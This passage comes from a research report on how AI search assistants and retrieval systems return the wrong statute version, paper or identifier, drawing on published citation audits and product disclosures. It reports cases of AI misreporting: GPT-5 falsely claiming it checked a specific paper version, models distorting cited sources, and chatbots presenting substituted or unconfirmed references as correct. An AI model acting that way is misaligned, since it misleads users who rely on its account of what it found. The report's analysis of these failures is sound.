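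Settling early on a likely candidate can raise average accuracy and still be a poor way to look up an unusual item. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate agent overall. It correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, while Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 68 that GLM 5.1 got wrong.

### A statute as it stood in a given year

Legislatures amend statutes but keep the section numbers, so a section number identifies a rule only together with a date. If a system finds the right section in the wrong version of the statute, the substitution is very hard to notice.

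Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this with 312 questions about German law. A language model wrote 697 candidate questions from pairs of old and new versions of the law, and two senior law students and a qualified lawyer rejected more than half. In one question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver on March 3, 2017, without asking an available judge. The order was unlawful then but would be lawful under the current text, which includes an exception that took effect on August 24, 2017.

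The researchers tested models without documents, with web search, and with two retrieval systems that read the date in the question and discarded versions of the statute not in force then. One system found the relevant sections by embedding, and the other had the model read the statute's table of contents. The table shows how often each model fully applied the right version. The first two rows cover 115 questions that depend on amendments made after the models' training, and the other rows cover 113 that depend on an older version.

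| Model and questions | No documents | Web search | Date filter, embeddings | Date filter, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, new law | 13.9% | 16.5% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, new law | 5.2% | 55.7% | 70.4% | 71.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.2, old law | 34.5% | 45.1% | 55.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old law | 15.0% | 62.8% | 73.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, old law | 12.4% | 15.0% | 47.8% | 46.9% |

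A language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed well with those of a legal expert on a sample of 192. The figures without documents probably understate what the models remember, because the models were instructed to rely only on the legal texts provided and to refuse if these weren't sufficient. Opus 4.5 refused to answer 25 of the 113 questions.

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can answer correctly even when it uses the wrong version of the law. Without documents, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40.0% of the questions about new law, but its legal reasoning was never fully correct.

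With web search, the average score for correct conclusions was 0.20 to 0.24 higher (on a 0-to-1 scale) for cases after October 2014 than for earlier ones. No other setting showed a statistically clear difference. This suggests that web searches tend to return current law and that the models often never received the old version. Prior and colleagues describe mixed evidence for a recency bias in the models themselves.

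A learned preference for recent text can also affect the choice among results. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment by Fang and colleagues, who added invented publication dates to passages without changing their content. Language models used as rerankers moved the passages with newer dates up the list, even though the models had all the evidence in their input.

Even when the date filter removed later versions from the results, ChatGPT-5.2 applied the right version at most 55.8% of the time. It may have relied on its memory of the current law, or the system may not have retrieved the relevant section. It also refused 11 to 15 of the questions. Prior and colleagues don't report how the errors divide among these causes.

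*Can LLMs Time Travel?* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Chinese law. One task gives models an article number and a year and asks for the exact text. It covers 13 amendment versions from 2000 to 2025. Models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near the end of their training data, and worse on older and newer ones. Most of the models had no search tool, so this pattern is a direct sign that they were relying on memory.

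Search agents could have avoided the problem by putting the year in their queries, but they seldom did. Fan and colleagues used two sets of test questions, in which 527 and 571 mentioned a year. The existing agents wrote between 97 and 227 queries per set that included a year. An agent they trained on questions from different amendment periods wrote 502 and 537.

On the recitation task, this agent scored 96.73 out of 100 for overlap with the correct text, compared with 63.30 for the best alternative. Most of the gap probably comes from its access to a local collection of statutes labelled by date, which the others lacked. A model that recites the wrong version of a statute still gets most of the credit if the amendment changed only a few words.

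An inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 concerned whether a will recorded on audio could replace a notarized one. Under the Inheritance Law of the time, it could not. The Civil Code of 2021 changed the priority of notarized wills, and the existing agents all applied it and reached the opposite result. The trained agent first found the change in the law through a web search, then retrieved the old article from the dated collection.

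### Judges that accept a near match

Many systems use a language model to decide whether a result meets the request. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check on such judgments. Its benchmark has 1,111 requests for computer science papers, such as those that use a certain method or stay within a stated scope. Several language models read each candidate's title and abstract and scored it as a mismatch, a partial match or a strict match. Only strict matches count as correct.

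Three experts with doctorates then rated 450 of these pairs, 150 from each score. Of the 150 that the models had scored as strict matches, the experts confirmed 129, rated 19 as partial and rejected 2, so 14% of the credited papers failed at least one condition of the request. Of the 150 partial matches, the experts upgraded 12 and downgraded 21.

Pan and colleagues trace typical disagreements to too much weight on a shared topic and too little on detailed conditions. The experts had the same titles and abstracts, so missing evidence doesn't explain the difference. In a known-item search, the year or edition may be the condition that identifies the item, and a judge that overlooks it will accept a substitute. The audit didn't include requests for a named item, where a judge has an exact string to compare.

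The search agents also had trouble with conditions, especially exclusions. One request was for work on remote replication but not local replication. The three agents used the excluded term as a search keyword, and none of them found any of the eight correct papers. In a smaller test of individual models, GPT-5.6 Sol found 81.7% of the relevant papers when a request named a dataset or other setting, but 40.5% when it set limits on scope. The relevant papers that these searches missed never reached a judge.

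### Models that write the identifier themselves

Generative retrieval uses the model's memory as the index. During training, the model learns to produce the identifier of a relevant document in response to a query. The identifier may be a number, a title or a phrase from the text. At search time, the model generates an identifier token by token, and the system looks up the corresponding document.

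An unrestricted model could write an identifier that doesn't exist. Most systems prevent this with constrained decoding, which at each step allows only tokens that continue some identifier in the collection. If a catalog contains RV-4471-B and RV-4471-C, the model can't write RV-4471-Q. But after "RV-4471-", both B and C are allowed, and the choice depends on the model's probabilities, so it can still return RV-4471-C when the user asked for RV-4471-B.

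When a model can only generate text that appears in the collection, a missing item can lead it to produce a wrong one. *Understanding and Debugging Failures in N-Gram-Based Generative Retrieval* (Takacs, Bracher and Vakulenko, 2026) gives the example of a model that begins to write "encephalitis" with the token "enc". If the collection contains "encode" but not "encephalitis", the model can only continue towards the unrelated word.

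Takacs and colleagues also review two errors that come from how models score unfinished identifiers. To save time, the system keeps only the few most likely beginnings at each step, so it may discard the right identifier before reaching the part that distinguishes it. Long identifiers are also at a disadvantage because the system multiplies the probabilities of their tokens. One token with a probability of 0.6 scores higher than five tokens with a probability of 0.8 each (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so a vague identifier such as "War" can outrank "The Napoleonic Wars".

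The retrieval systems SEAL and MINDER generate many short phrases and rank passages by which of those phrases they contain. In tests of the two systems, about 85% of the generated phrases were single tokens, which seldom point to one passage. On 6,515 questions about Wikipedia, SEAL ranked a correct passage first 75.0% of the time when the answer was among the phrases it had generated, and 34.9% when it wasn't.

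Takacs and colleagues conclude that SEAL often answers from memory and then finds a passage to match. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because questions whose answers a model can generate may be easier in other ways, and the answer is a good search phrase whether or not it comes from memory.

Their individual examples are more telling, though they call them anecdotal. Asked where "the southern song" had their capital, SEAL returned passages about country music and the American South, although the Southern Song were a Chinese dynasty. Asked who "the last king of scotland" was based on, it returned passages about Scottish monarchs. *The Last King of Scotland* is a film about the Ugandan president Idi Amin, so SEAL had treated an exact identifier as a description. In both cases, the more familiar meaning steered the search before SEAL had retrieved any passage that could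 contradict it.

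## What audits of citation requests have measured

An audit tests a finished product by sending it requests and checking the results. This is closer to a user's experience than experiments on single stages, but it reveals less about what caused an error. Most citation audits request papers on a topic. Only a few request a specific paper, and those can measure substitution directly.

### Papers requested by title and first author

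The Yamashita swap comes from one of these audits. Rao and Callison-Burch asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search on, for BibTeX entries for 931 papers. BibTeX is a plain-text format that stores a reference in separate fields, such as title, year and DOI. The papers came from 40 journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Each request read "Give me the BibTeX for", followed by the exact title and the first author. The requests left out the DOI, year and journal, as a researcher usually would.

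This produced 2,793 references with nine fields each. A program compared the fields with records from bibliographic databases, and a small Gemini model judged the 6% that the program couldn't settle. Each field got one of six labels: correct, missing, fabricated, partly correct, substituted or not applicable. "Substituted" means the value belongs to a different paper or the wrong version of the right one.

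The models got 83.6% of applicable fields right, omitted 10.1%, got 3.5% partly right, fabricated 1.8% and substituted 1.0%. Every field was right in 50.9% of the references. This percentage understates how well the models found papers, because a reference missing only its issue number doesn't count as fully correct, and the models omitted about a quarter of the issue numbers. Gemini got 88.9% of fields right, GPT-5 81.4% and Claude 80.4%. GPT-5 fabricated the most details, and Claude omitted the most.

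### How many references were to the wrong paper

Rao and Callison-Burch count a reference as a wholesale substitution if at least three of its fields are labeled "substituted". Only 14 of the 1,372 faulty references meet this definition, or 0.5% of all references. Another 895 have one or two wrong fields. The remaining 463, which they call mixed, have three or more wrong fields but at most two labeled "substituted".

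The 0.5% is best treated as a minimum because the count could miss similar swaps. The Yamashita reference only just qualifies, with its title, journal and DOI, and would have counted as mixed if GPT-5 had omitted the DOI. A swap for another paper in the requested journal could also have been missed.

The "substituted" label covers about 230 fields, 188 of them from GPT-5 and Claude. The 14 references in the wholesale group account for at least 42 of the 230, so at most about 190 belong to other references. If each of those came from a different swapped paper, the total number of swapped papers would be about 7% of all references. The real figure is probably much lower, because the label can also apply to a preprint's DOI on an otherwise correct reference.

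Ninety-four references gave the wrong venue. Some gave a preprint instead of the conference paper. Others gave a sibling journal, such as *JCO Oncology Practice* instead of the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, or *Physical Review A* instead of *Physical Review Letters*. With a sibling journal, the model may have found a different paper, or it may have found the right one and written down the wrong journal.

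The preprints are weaker evidence of error. Rao and Callison-Burch meant to accept any legitimate version of a paper, but their records listed a preprint for only 5 of the 247 AI papers they first sampled, compared with 112 of the 250 quantum computing papers. AI researchers routinely post preprints, so the scoring probably marked some legitimate versions as wrong.

A human checker relabelled 521 of the Gemini judge's values, and the new labels suggest that the judge also missed substitutions. The judge had called 98 values substituted, and the checker agreed on 69. But the checker found another 28 substitutions among values that the judge had called fabricated or partly correct, so the two totals are almost the same (98 and 97). The checker changed "substituted" to "partly correct" only 16 times across all fields, so preprints can't explain all 29 disagreements over DOIs, although Rao and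 Callison-Burch say they do. The sample also includes references from their tests of a correction tool, so it gives only a rough check on the main results.

The main scoring compared only the first author's surname. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames to match, 310 more references failed. Most had shortened lists, extra names or formatting differences, but in 23% of them, about 70 references, few of the surnames matched. These could be more swaps, where the reference is to another paper by the same first author, or they could be the right paper with invented co-authors. The published figures don't separate the two.

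### Errors that occur together

Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated how often one wrong field accompanied another. When the author was wrong, the title was wrong 71% of the time and the venue 77%. When the venue was wrong, the DOI was wrong 98% of the time. They interpret these clusters as a sign that the model had retrieved a different paper.

Counting missing fields as wrong inflates these figures, because a reply with no usable reference gets every field wrong at once. The entry type gives a rough count of such replies, since every BibTeX entry begins with one, such as "article". It was correct in 91.1% of cases and fabricated in 3.7%, which leaves about 5%, or 145 replies, with no entry at all. The author was wrong in only 8.9% of cases, so these empty replies make up more than half of the author errors. Without them, a wrong author would come with a wrong title roughly 30% of the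 time, which is still about twice the rate for all non-empty references but much weaker evidence of whole references being swapped.

The mixed group also includes the empty replies because they have many errors and no substitutions. Without them, about 320 mixed references remain, some of which are probably swaps with fewer than three labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch recommend checking the author, venue and year to catch a wrong paper. In the Yamashita case, only the venue would have revealed the swap. All three checks would miss a swap between two papers by the same author in the same journal and year.

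### Memory, indexing and recent papers

The audit divided the papers into highly cited ones from 2010 to 2022, rarely cited ones from 2015 to 2025, and recent ones from 2025 and 2026. The table shows the percentage of fields that were correct.

| Papers | Number | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 393 | 91.7 | 93.4 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
| Rarely cited | 347 | 81.4 | 77.8 | 86.8 | 82.0 |
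| Recent | 191 | 56.9 | 54.7 | 83.4 | 65.0 |

Rao and Callison-Burch see the fall from 92.7% to 65.0% as proof that models rely heavily on parametric memory even when they can search. But the model is less likely to have memorized a recent paper than a famous one, and the search engine is also less likely to have indexed it.

Rao and Callison-Burch's own data show that the second difference matters. GPT-5's training data ends in October 2024, before any of the recent papers appeared in a journal or at a conference. Yet its accuracy was 59.7% on AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% on those from 2026. They attribute this drop to slow indexing. Some of the 2025 papers may have circulated as preprints before the cutoff, but memory of those could explain only a small part of the 25-point drop.

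Memory also doesn't easily explain Gemini's results. Its training data ends in January 2025 and so should include few of the recent papers, but its accuracy falls by only 9.7 points, compared with 34.8 for GPT-5 and 38.7 for Claude. Better search results, or better use of them, would more easily explain the small drop.

Empty replies probably also account for part of the fall. The entry-type figures for each group imply that between 10% and 25% of the requests for recent papers produced no usable reference. Excluding these requests would raise the accuracy for recent papers to between about 72% and 87%, and shrink the gap from 27.7 points to between 6 and 21.

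The 10.7-point drop from popular to rarely cited papers is a better measure of the role of memory, because search engines have had years to index most papers in both groups. But fewer web pages mention rarely cited papers, so some of the drop may come from search rather than memory.

### Several exact titles at once

In *PaperAsk*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots handle lists of paper titles. They sampled computer science papers from the preprint server arXiv and confirmed by hand that a Google or Bing search for each title, limited to arXiv, returned the right paper first. They then gave the web versions of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lists of three, five or ten exact titles and asked for a BibTeX entry for each title.

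A request failed if any entry had a wrong or missing detail, so longer lists had more chances to fail. The table gives the failure rate per request and, in parentheses, the error rate per title that would produce that rate if the errors were independent.

| Titles in the list | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% (0.7%) | 9% (3.1%) | 3% (1.0%) |
| 5 | 18% (3.9%) | 26% (5.8%) | 13% (2.7%) |
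| 10 | 98% (32%) | 78% (14%) | 48% (6.3%) |

The strict scoring therefore explains only part of the rise. Each title was also more likely to be wrong in a longer list, and Wu and colleagues report that the same papers came back correctly when requested one at a time.

Wu and colleagues divide the failures into incomplete responses, wrong details, and irrelevant entries, meaning ones from outside arXiv. GPT-5's failures were mostly incomplete responses. They write that it refused 66% of the requests, which must refer to the requests for lists of ten, since its overall failure rate was far lower. An incomplete list is inconvenient, but the user can see that something is missing.

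Gemini always returned as many entries as the user had asked for. In 35% of its responses to requests for ten entries, at least one entry had an arXiv number that belongs to a different paper. Wu and colleagues call these numbers fabricated. arXiv numbers its papers in sequence, so a number that a model makes up in the right format will usually belong to a real paper. A wrong arXiv number is therefore poor evidence that the model retrieved the other paper.

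The "irrelevant" entries may be less serious than the label suggests, because an entry from outside arXiv can describe the published version of the right paper. Wu and colleagues checked the models' sources and found references copied from GitHub and Hugging Face pages, some of which contradicted one another. They think ChatGPT withheld an entry when its sources conflicted, while Gemini filled in the details anyway.

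Giving the model a paper's web address didn't confine its search to that paper either. In another test, Wu and colleagues supplied three addresses, each with a claim to check against the paper. The web versions failed 12% to 18% of the time and often consulted several times as many sources as requested. When they instead supplied the full text through the API, the same models failed only 1% to 3% of the time. Since the models could read the papers, the problem was likely how the web versions handled sources.

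In one of their examples, GPT-5 substituted one version of a paper for another. They asked it for the caption of the last table in the conference version of "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. GPT-5 said it had checked that version and gave the caption of a fourth table, but the conference version has only three tables. The preprint has a fourth, on the topic GPT-5 described.

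### Vague requests and quotations from the news

*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (Szeider, 2026) counts wrong papers as a separate category. Its experiment, repeated three times, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on requests for 104 computer science papers. With web search, Claude returned a wrong paper for 18.6% of requests, nothing for 30.1%, and a fully correct reference for 28.2%.

The high rate of wrong papers comes largely from Szeider's deliberately vague requests. One was for "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and another was just "Chaki ieee25". No system can reliably pick out one paper from a surname, a publisher and a year. Rao and Callison-Burch supplied full titles and found far fewer clear swaps, which suggests that an exact title helps a great deal. However, the two audits also differ in their models and scoring.

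Searching a database of papers seems to have helped Claude return fewer wrong papers, even with vague requests. Among the requests it answered, the share of wrong papers fell from about 27% with web search to 15% or 16% with the bibliography DBLP. Szeider concludes that ambiguity caused the wrong papers, not the method of search, because the rate across all requests was still about 15% with DBLP. But that rate includes requests that got no answer, which were more common with web search. With DBLP, Claude answered nearly every request.

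Even when Claude had the right paper, it sometimes changed an author's name in what Szeider describes as a correction of unfamiliar names to familiar ones. With web search, it changed "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad", a small but clear example of a learned prior overriding the text.

In journalism, the Tow Center at Columbia University tested the opposite kind of request, one with plenty of exact text but no title. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports the results from February 2025. The researchers took passages from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose passages that brought up the original within the first three results when pasted into Google, so each quotation worked much like an identifier.

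Across the 1,600 requests, the tools gave wrong answers more than 60% of the time, with rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source in 115 of its 200 answers. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses. Copilot was the only tool that declined more requests than it answered.

The 60% figure also includes answers that named the right article but gave a broken link, so it isn't a rate of substitution. Of Grok 3's 200 links, 154 led to error pages. In other cases, the tool cited a copy of the article, as Perplexity Pro did when it linked to syndicated versions on other sites for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles. Readers get the same text, but the *Tribune* loses the visit and the credit.

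Some publishers also block the tools' crawlers, so an article may not have been available. The researchers expected the tools to decline in those cases, just as a keyword index returns nothing when it has no match. They ran each request once and warn that a repeat would probably give different answers. All eight tools have changed a great deal since early 2025.

### Wrong DOIs and PubMed numbers

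Reports that AI search gives wrong identifiers for medical papers come from *Errors in AI-Assisted Retrieval of Medical Literature*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026). They gave the free versions of five chatbots the abstracts of 40 recent articles from four leading medical journals. For each article, they asked each chatbot for ten related references, with the DOI, the number in PubMed (the main index of biomedical papers) and a Google Scholar link. The table shows how many of each chatbot's 400 references had a valid identifier.

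| Chatbot | Valid DOI | Valid PubMed number | Valid Google Scholar link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 253 | 146 | 346 |
| ChatGPT | 193 | 131 | 220 |
| DeepSeek | 70 | 33 | 177 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 35 | 47 |
| Gemini | 53 | 27 | 56 |

Overall, 31% of the references had a valid DOI and 19% had a valid PubMed number. These percentages are slightly too low as measures of accuracy, because some papers have no PubMed number.

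Gao and colleagues classed 47.8% of the references as complete misses, with rates ranging from 11.2% for Grok to 78.5% for Gemini. A reference was a complete miss if none of its identifiers was valid and it didn't appear in the original article's reference list. Both an invented paper and a real, relevant paper with three wrong identifiers could meet this definition. Gao and colleagues don't report how many there were of each, so the 47.8% can't be read as the share of invented papers.

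The researchers also asked every chatbot to confirm the identifiers before recording them, and concluded that this had little effect. They did not test the chatbots without this step, so the evidence for that conclusion is thin. But most of the confirmed identifiers were still wrong, which is reason enough not to rely on a chatbot's confirmation.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* counted wrong PubMed numbers separately from fabricated references. It checked 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave in support of orthopaedic guidelines. The PubMed number was wrong in 37.3% of them, but only 7.1% were fabricated, so most of the wrong numbers belonged to references for real papers. About half of the references (49.3%) had no errors.

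PubMed numbers run in sequence, as arXiv numbers do, so a wrong one usually leads to a different medical article. A reader who follows the number will probably notice if the article is about an unrelated disease, but a program that collects papers by number may store the article under the title of the intended paper.

*Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* was a smaller test of a later model, covering 45 references from a single output. Eleven fully matched PubMed, 19 cited real papers but contained errors, and the researchers couldn't verify the other 15 as articles in PubMed. Some references were repeats, and only 4 of the 36 distinct ones were fully accurate. The sample is too small to establish whether ChatGPT had improved.

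All three medical studies asked for references on a subject without naming a paper. They are good evidence that a chatbot can attach the wrong identifier to a reference, but they don't measure how often a user who supplies an identifier gets a different item.

### Real sources that don't support the answer

A citation can also lead to a real page that doesn't contain what the answer attributes to it. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, downloaded the cited pages, and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with the answers. This gave them 761,495 citations to score.

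In 30.6% of the citations, the answer distorted the source or made a claim that the source didn't contain. In 27.1%, the source was an unsuitable type, such as a personal blog cited for a medical question. The two problems were largely separate. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time and misreported its sources 42.3% of the time, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time and misreported them 12.3% of the time.

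All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, so a reader could not have judged their citations from the answers alone. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and reported its information accurately. Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed when checked against the source.

Seo and colleagues found that the choice of provider explained 88% to 96% of the variation in quality, and that larger models from the same provider did little better. They suspect that the search systems behind the models account for the differences between providers. That fits the results for source type, because the search determines which pages a model can cite. It fits the results for distorted sources less well, because distortion requires the model to misread or ignore a page. One of Perplexity's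 reasoning models also distorted sources about half as often as its ordinary model.

The 30.6% may include false alarms. The researchers could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and if the saved text of a page was incomplete, a correct claim could look invented. They argue that the real failure rates are higher, because the pages they couldn't download were often forums. None of the questions asked for a particular document, but the audit shows that a working link to a real page is not enough to verify an answer. The same problem arises when one paper is swapped for another.

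### Counts of references that don't exist

Audits of published papers usually look for fabrication, and their figures do not measure rates of substitution. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The researchers searched for each reference's title in several databases and tracked the share they couldn't find. Some references had always failed to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models came into wide use. They estimated 146,932 non-existent references for 2025.

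By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint site for the social sciences. These percentages are much lower than the error rates in tests of chatbots, mainly because most references in a paper don't come from a chatbot and authors catch some of the errors.

This method cannot detect a swapped paper. If an author had pasted in the wrong Yamashita reference, its title would have matched a real record and counted as valid. Nobody has measured how many swapped references are in the literature, and there could be fewer of them than invented ones or several times more. Checks by journals are unlikely to help much. Zhao and colleagues tracked preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the non-existent references remained in the published versions. A wrong reference should be even harder for an editor to spot when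 it points to a real paper on the right subject.

The matching could also miss some non-existent papers. If a title was missing from the main databases, Zhao and colleagues looked it up in Google Scholar and accepted it if several papers cited it consistently. This is a sensible way to find obscure books and reports, but it would probably also accept the non-existent but much-cited paper attributed to Gerard Salton. An AI tool that searches the web could make the same mistake, because repeated citations make a non-existent paper look established.

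Catalogues also contain plainer errors. Rao and Callison-Burch drew their papers from OpenAlex, a large open catalogue of research, and had to remove 66 of the first 997. Some were corrections, news items or whole conference volumes listed as research papers, and others had the wrong year. For 54 of the medical papers, searching bibliographic databases by title returned a record with a different title. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the titles and rejected these records. A system that accepted the first result would have substituted a different record, with no language model involved.

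Tools built for academic search seem to invent far fewer papers than general chatbots do. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a 2024 test by Aljamaan and colleagues in which tools such as Elicit and SciSpace scored close to zero on a scale of reference errors, while chatbots without search got the worst possible score. This is probably because the academic tools take references from their own index and can cite only papers with a record there. This protects against fabricated references, but a tool can still replace the requested paper with its nearest neighbour in the index, which is also a real paper.

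### Newer models

*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the most recent audit, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in July 2026. Its questions came from 20 new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses the evidence for medical treatments. Each review lists the studies its experts included and those they considered but excluded, which gave the researchers a standard for comparison.

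Liu and colleagues found that invented studies had almost disappeared. The chatbots cited about 7,700 studies in 720 responses, and the researchers identified all but 23, which were all cited by Claude. About 3% of the matched citations had an error in their details. These results look far better than those for ChatGPT-5 in orthopaedics, but the scoring was also more generous. The researchers accepted any information that pointed to one study, such as a trial name or a working link, rather than requiring a full reference.

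On average, a response cited 39.2% of the studies that Cochrane had included. The figure was 63.1% for GPT-5.5, 37.0% for Claude and 17.3% for Gemini, which cited only about four studies per response. About 11% of the studies cited in a typical response were ones the experts had excluded. These are near neighbours in a sense, because they were close enough to the question for an expert to consider but failed at least one condition.

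The chatbots were more likely to cite large trials. The odds that at least one response would cite a study rose by 50% with each doubling of its size, while the number of citations a study had received made no clear difference after accounting for size. Favouring large trials is reasonable in an answer about a treatment, but it would be a problem for a user who wanted one particular small study. This audit didn't test such requests.

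Liu and colleagues also asked every question four times. The overlap between the Cochrane studies in two responses, where 1 means identical lists, averaged 0.80 for GPT-5.5, 0.61 for Claude and 0.56 for Gemini. Rao and Callison-Burch asked each model for each paper only once, so their results for individual papers could change on a second attempt, even if the averages stayed much the same.

No audit appears to have given these newer models exact titles, case citations or part numbers and counted how often they returned a different item. Rao and Callison-Burch have released the 931 papers used in their test, so repeating it on current models would be fairly easy, preferably with a person checking whether each reference is to the right paper.

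## What users are told when the query or the item changes

Audits of citation requests count wrong items, but the harm also depends on what the assistant tells the user. If the assistant offers a related paper without saying that it couldn't find the requested one, the user may well cite the substitute because they don't know to keep looking.

### Four levels of disclosure

The weakest form of disclosure is a general notice, such as a help page explaining that the assistant rewrites queries. Query display shows the user the exact words the assistant sent to the search engine, and item display shows the title, number or address of what came back. The strongest is a mismatch statement, in which the assistant tells the user that the item is not the one they requested.

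The table applies these levels to the request for Yamashita's paper on relapse site. GPT-5 returned the reference shown, but the query and the final message are invented.

| Level | What the user sees | What the user still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | A help page about query rewriting | Whether the assistant rewrote this query |
| Query display | "Yamashita 2016 relapse site radical nephroureterectomy" | Which paper the search found |
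| Item display | A full reference to "Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy" | Whether this is the requested paper |
| Mismatch statement | "I couldn't find the paper you named. This is a different one by the same first author." | Where the requested paper is |

An assistant could publish the notice, display the query and give the full reference, and still mislead the user. The query contains the right words, and the reference has the right author, year and operation. Someone who copied the title from another paper's reference list may not remember it well enough to notice that the title in the reply is different. They asked for a specific paper's reference, so they would naturally assume that they got it.

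Showing the query can even add to the false confidence if the query was correct and the index or the model swapped the paper afterward. It is more useful when the query itself caused the error, as in the car searches where models sent "used" for "certified pre-owned". A user who saw that query would know that it left out "certified".

A system can tell users that a result doesn't match their request only if it compares the two. If it doesn't tell them, users have to make the comparison themselves. An assistant can also discourage users from checking, as GPT-5 did in the PaperAsk test when it wrongly claimed that its answer came from the requested version of a paper.

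### Spelling corrections in web search

Web search engines have a convention for a simpler version of this problem. When Google's web search corrects a likely typing error, it puts "Showing results for" and the corrected words above the results, with a link to search for the original words. When the correction is less certain, it searches for the original words and shows "Did you mean" followed by the alternative. One of Google's search interfaces for businesses returns the corrected spelling in a separate field, so a shop's website can show it next to what the customer typed.

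The notice works well because it appears only after a correction, which the user can undo with one click. The user also still chooses among the results. An AI assistant may turn one message into several queries, read the results and return a single item, so a link back to the original query would restore only part of the choice.

### What the products display

According to Microsoft's support page, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat has a Sources button under the answer that shows the exact query Copilot sent to Bing and the sources it used. Copilot builds the query from a few words of the prompt and sends the whole prompt only if it is very short, such as "New York City weather". A part number entered alone would probably reach Bing unchanged. A long title might lose some words, but the user could check by clicking Sources.

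An older Microsoft page gives examples of how Copilot rewrites queries. Copilot turns a request for financial information about a company called Fabrikam, including its business strategy, into two searches, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". When another user asks whether Fabrikam has announced an approach like the one in an internal document, Copilot identifies clean energy policy as the document's theme and adds it to the query, even if the user's question doesn't mention it.

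The same page describes limits that may have changed since. The queries appeared in the chat product but not in the Copilot pane inside Word or PowerPoint, where people writing papers are likely to want references. They also disappeared from the chat after 24 hours, so an author who discovered a wrong reference a week later would have had to ask an administrator to search a log of the queries.

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT includes the general notice about rewriting, with the CCR8 example. It describes a Sources list of cited pages and other relevant links, but no way to see the query. It advises users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, and to ask ChatGPT to search again with a specific source, date or location if a result looks wrong. This is sensible advice, but users may not think to search again when a wrong reference looks right, as the Yamashita one does.

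According to Anthropic's help page, the Claude app shows an indicator while it searches, then gives citations, source links and sometimes quotations. Scrunch's *Anthropic has released web search for Claude* (2025) described the app as also showing the search terms and the results Claude hadn't cited. This is weak evidence about the app today because it was a marketing company's first impression when the feature launched in March 2025.

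Perplexity clearly shows users the items it cites. It promises citations with every response, and users can hover over a citation to see a snippet of the source, according to LangChain's case study *An AI answer engine that lets you handle complex query searches*. Perplexity's *What is Pro Search?* explains that its advanced mode runs several searches for a question, but it is less clear whether users can see the exact search strings.

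Google's developer documentation covers apps that other companies build on its Gemini models, not Google's own Gemini app or AI Mode. An older version of the guide describes "Search Suggestions" that lead users to the search results behind an answer. The current guide still includes them as a ready-made widget, which would let users of these apps look through the results and perhaps find the right item.

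### What the programming interfaces return

An app can show its users only what the model's API returns. The table compares current documentation from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (*Web search tool*).

| Interface | Search queries | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses | Usually in the response, "but not always" | Cited addresses, plus every address consulted if the developer asks |
| OpenAI, Chat Completions (older) | Not among the listed outputs | Cited addresses |
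| Google, Gemini | In the response | Cited addresses, plus the search widget |
| Anthropic, Messages | In the response by default | Title and address of each result, plus short quotations for citations |

Google's *GroundingMetadata* for its enterprise interface also lists a field for the web queries. AIsa resells access to Perplexity's search model, and its *Sonar* documentation lists fields for citations and search results alongside the answer.

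In early 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch reported that the OpenAI and Google interfaces returned the search queries but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's current documentation contradicts the claim about its interface, with a sample response that includes the query "claude shannon birth date" in a block just before the results.

The difference probably didn't exist at the time either. Anthropic's documentation from September 2025 covers the version of the tool that Rao and Callison-Burch tested and has the same example. They may have looked for the query in the block of results, which doesn't contain it. Documentation can be wrong about what a service returns, but a single test request would settle the question.

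In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude by default writes code that filters the search results before Claude reads them. This keeps irrelevant text out, but it could also remove the requested record. The response normally includes the searches that the code ran and their results, so a developer could look for the record there. Developers can switch off the raw results, but this also removes the queries.

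The interface returns an empty list when a search finds no matches and an error code when a search fails. The error code comes inside a response whose overall status is still "success", so an app that checks only that status would miss the failure. The user learns of either outcome only if Claude or the app reports it.

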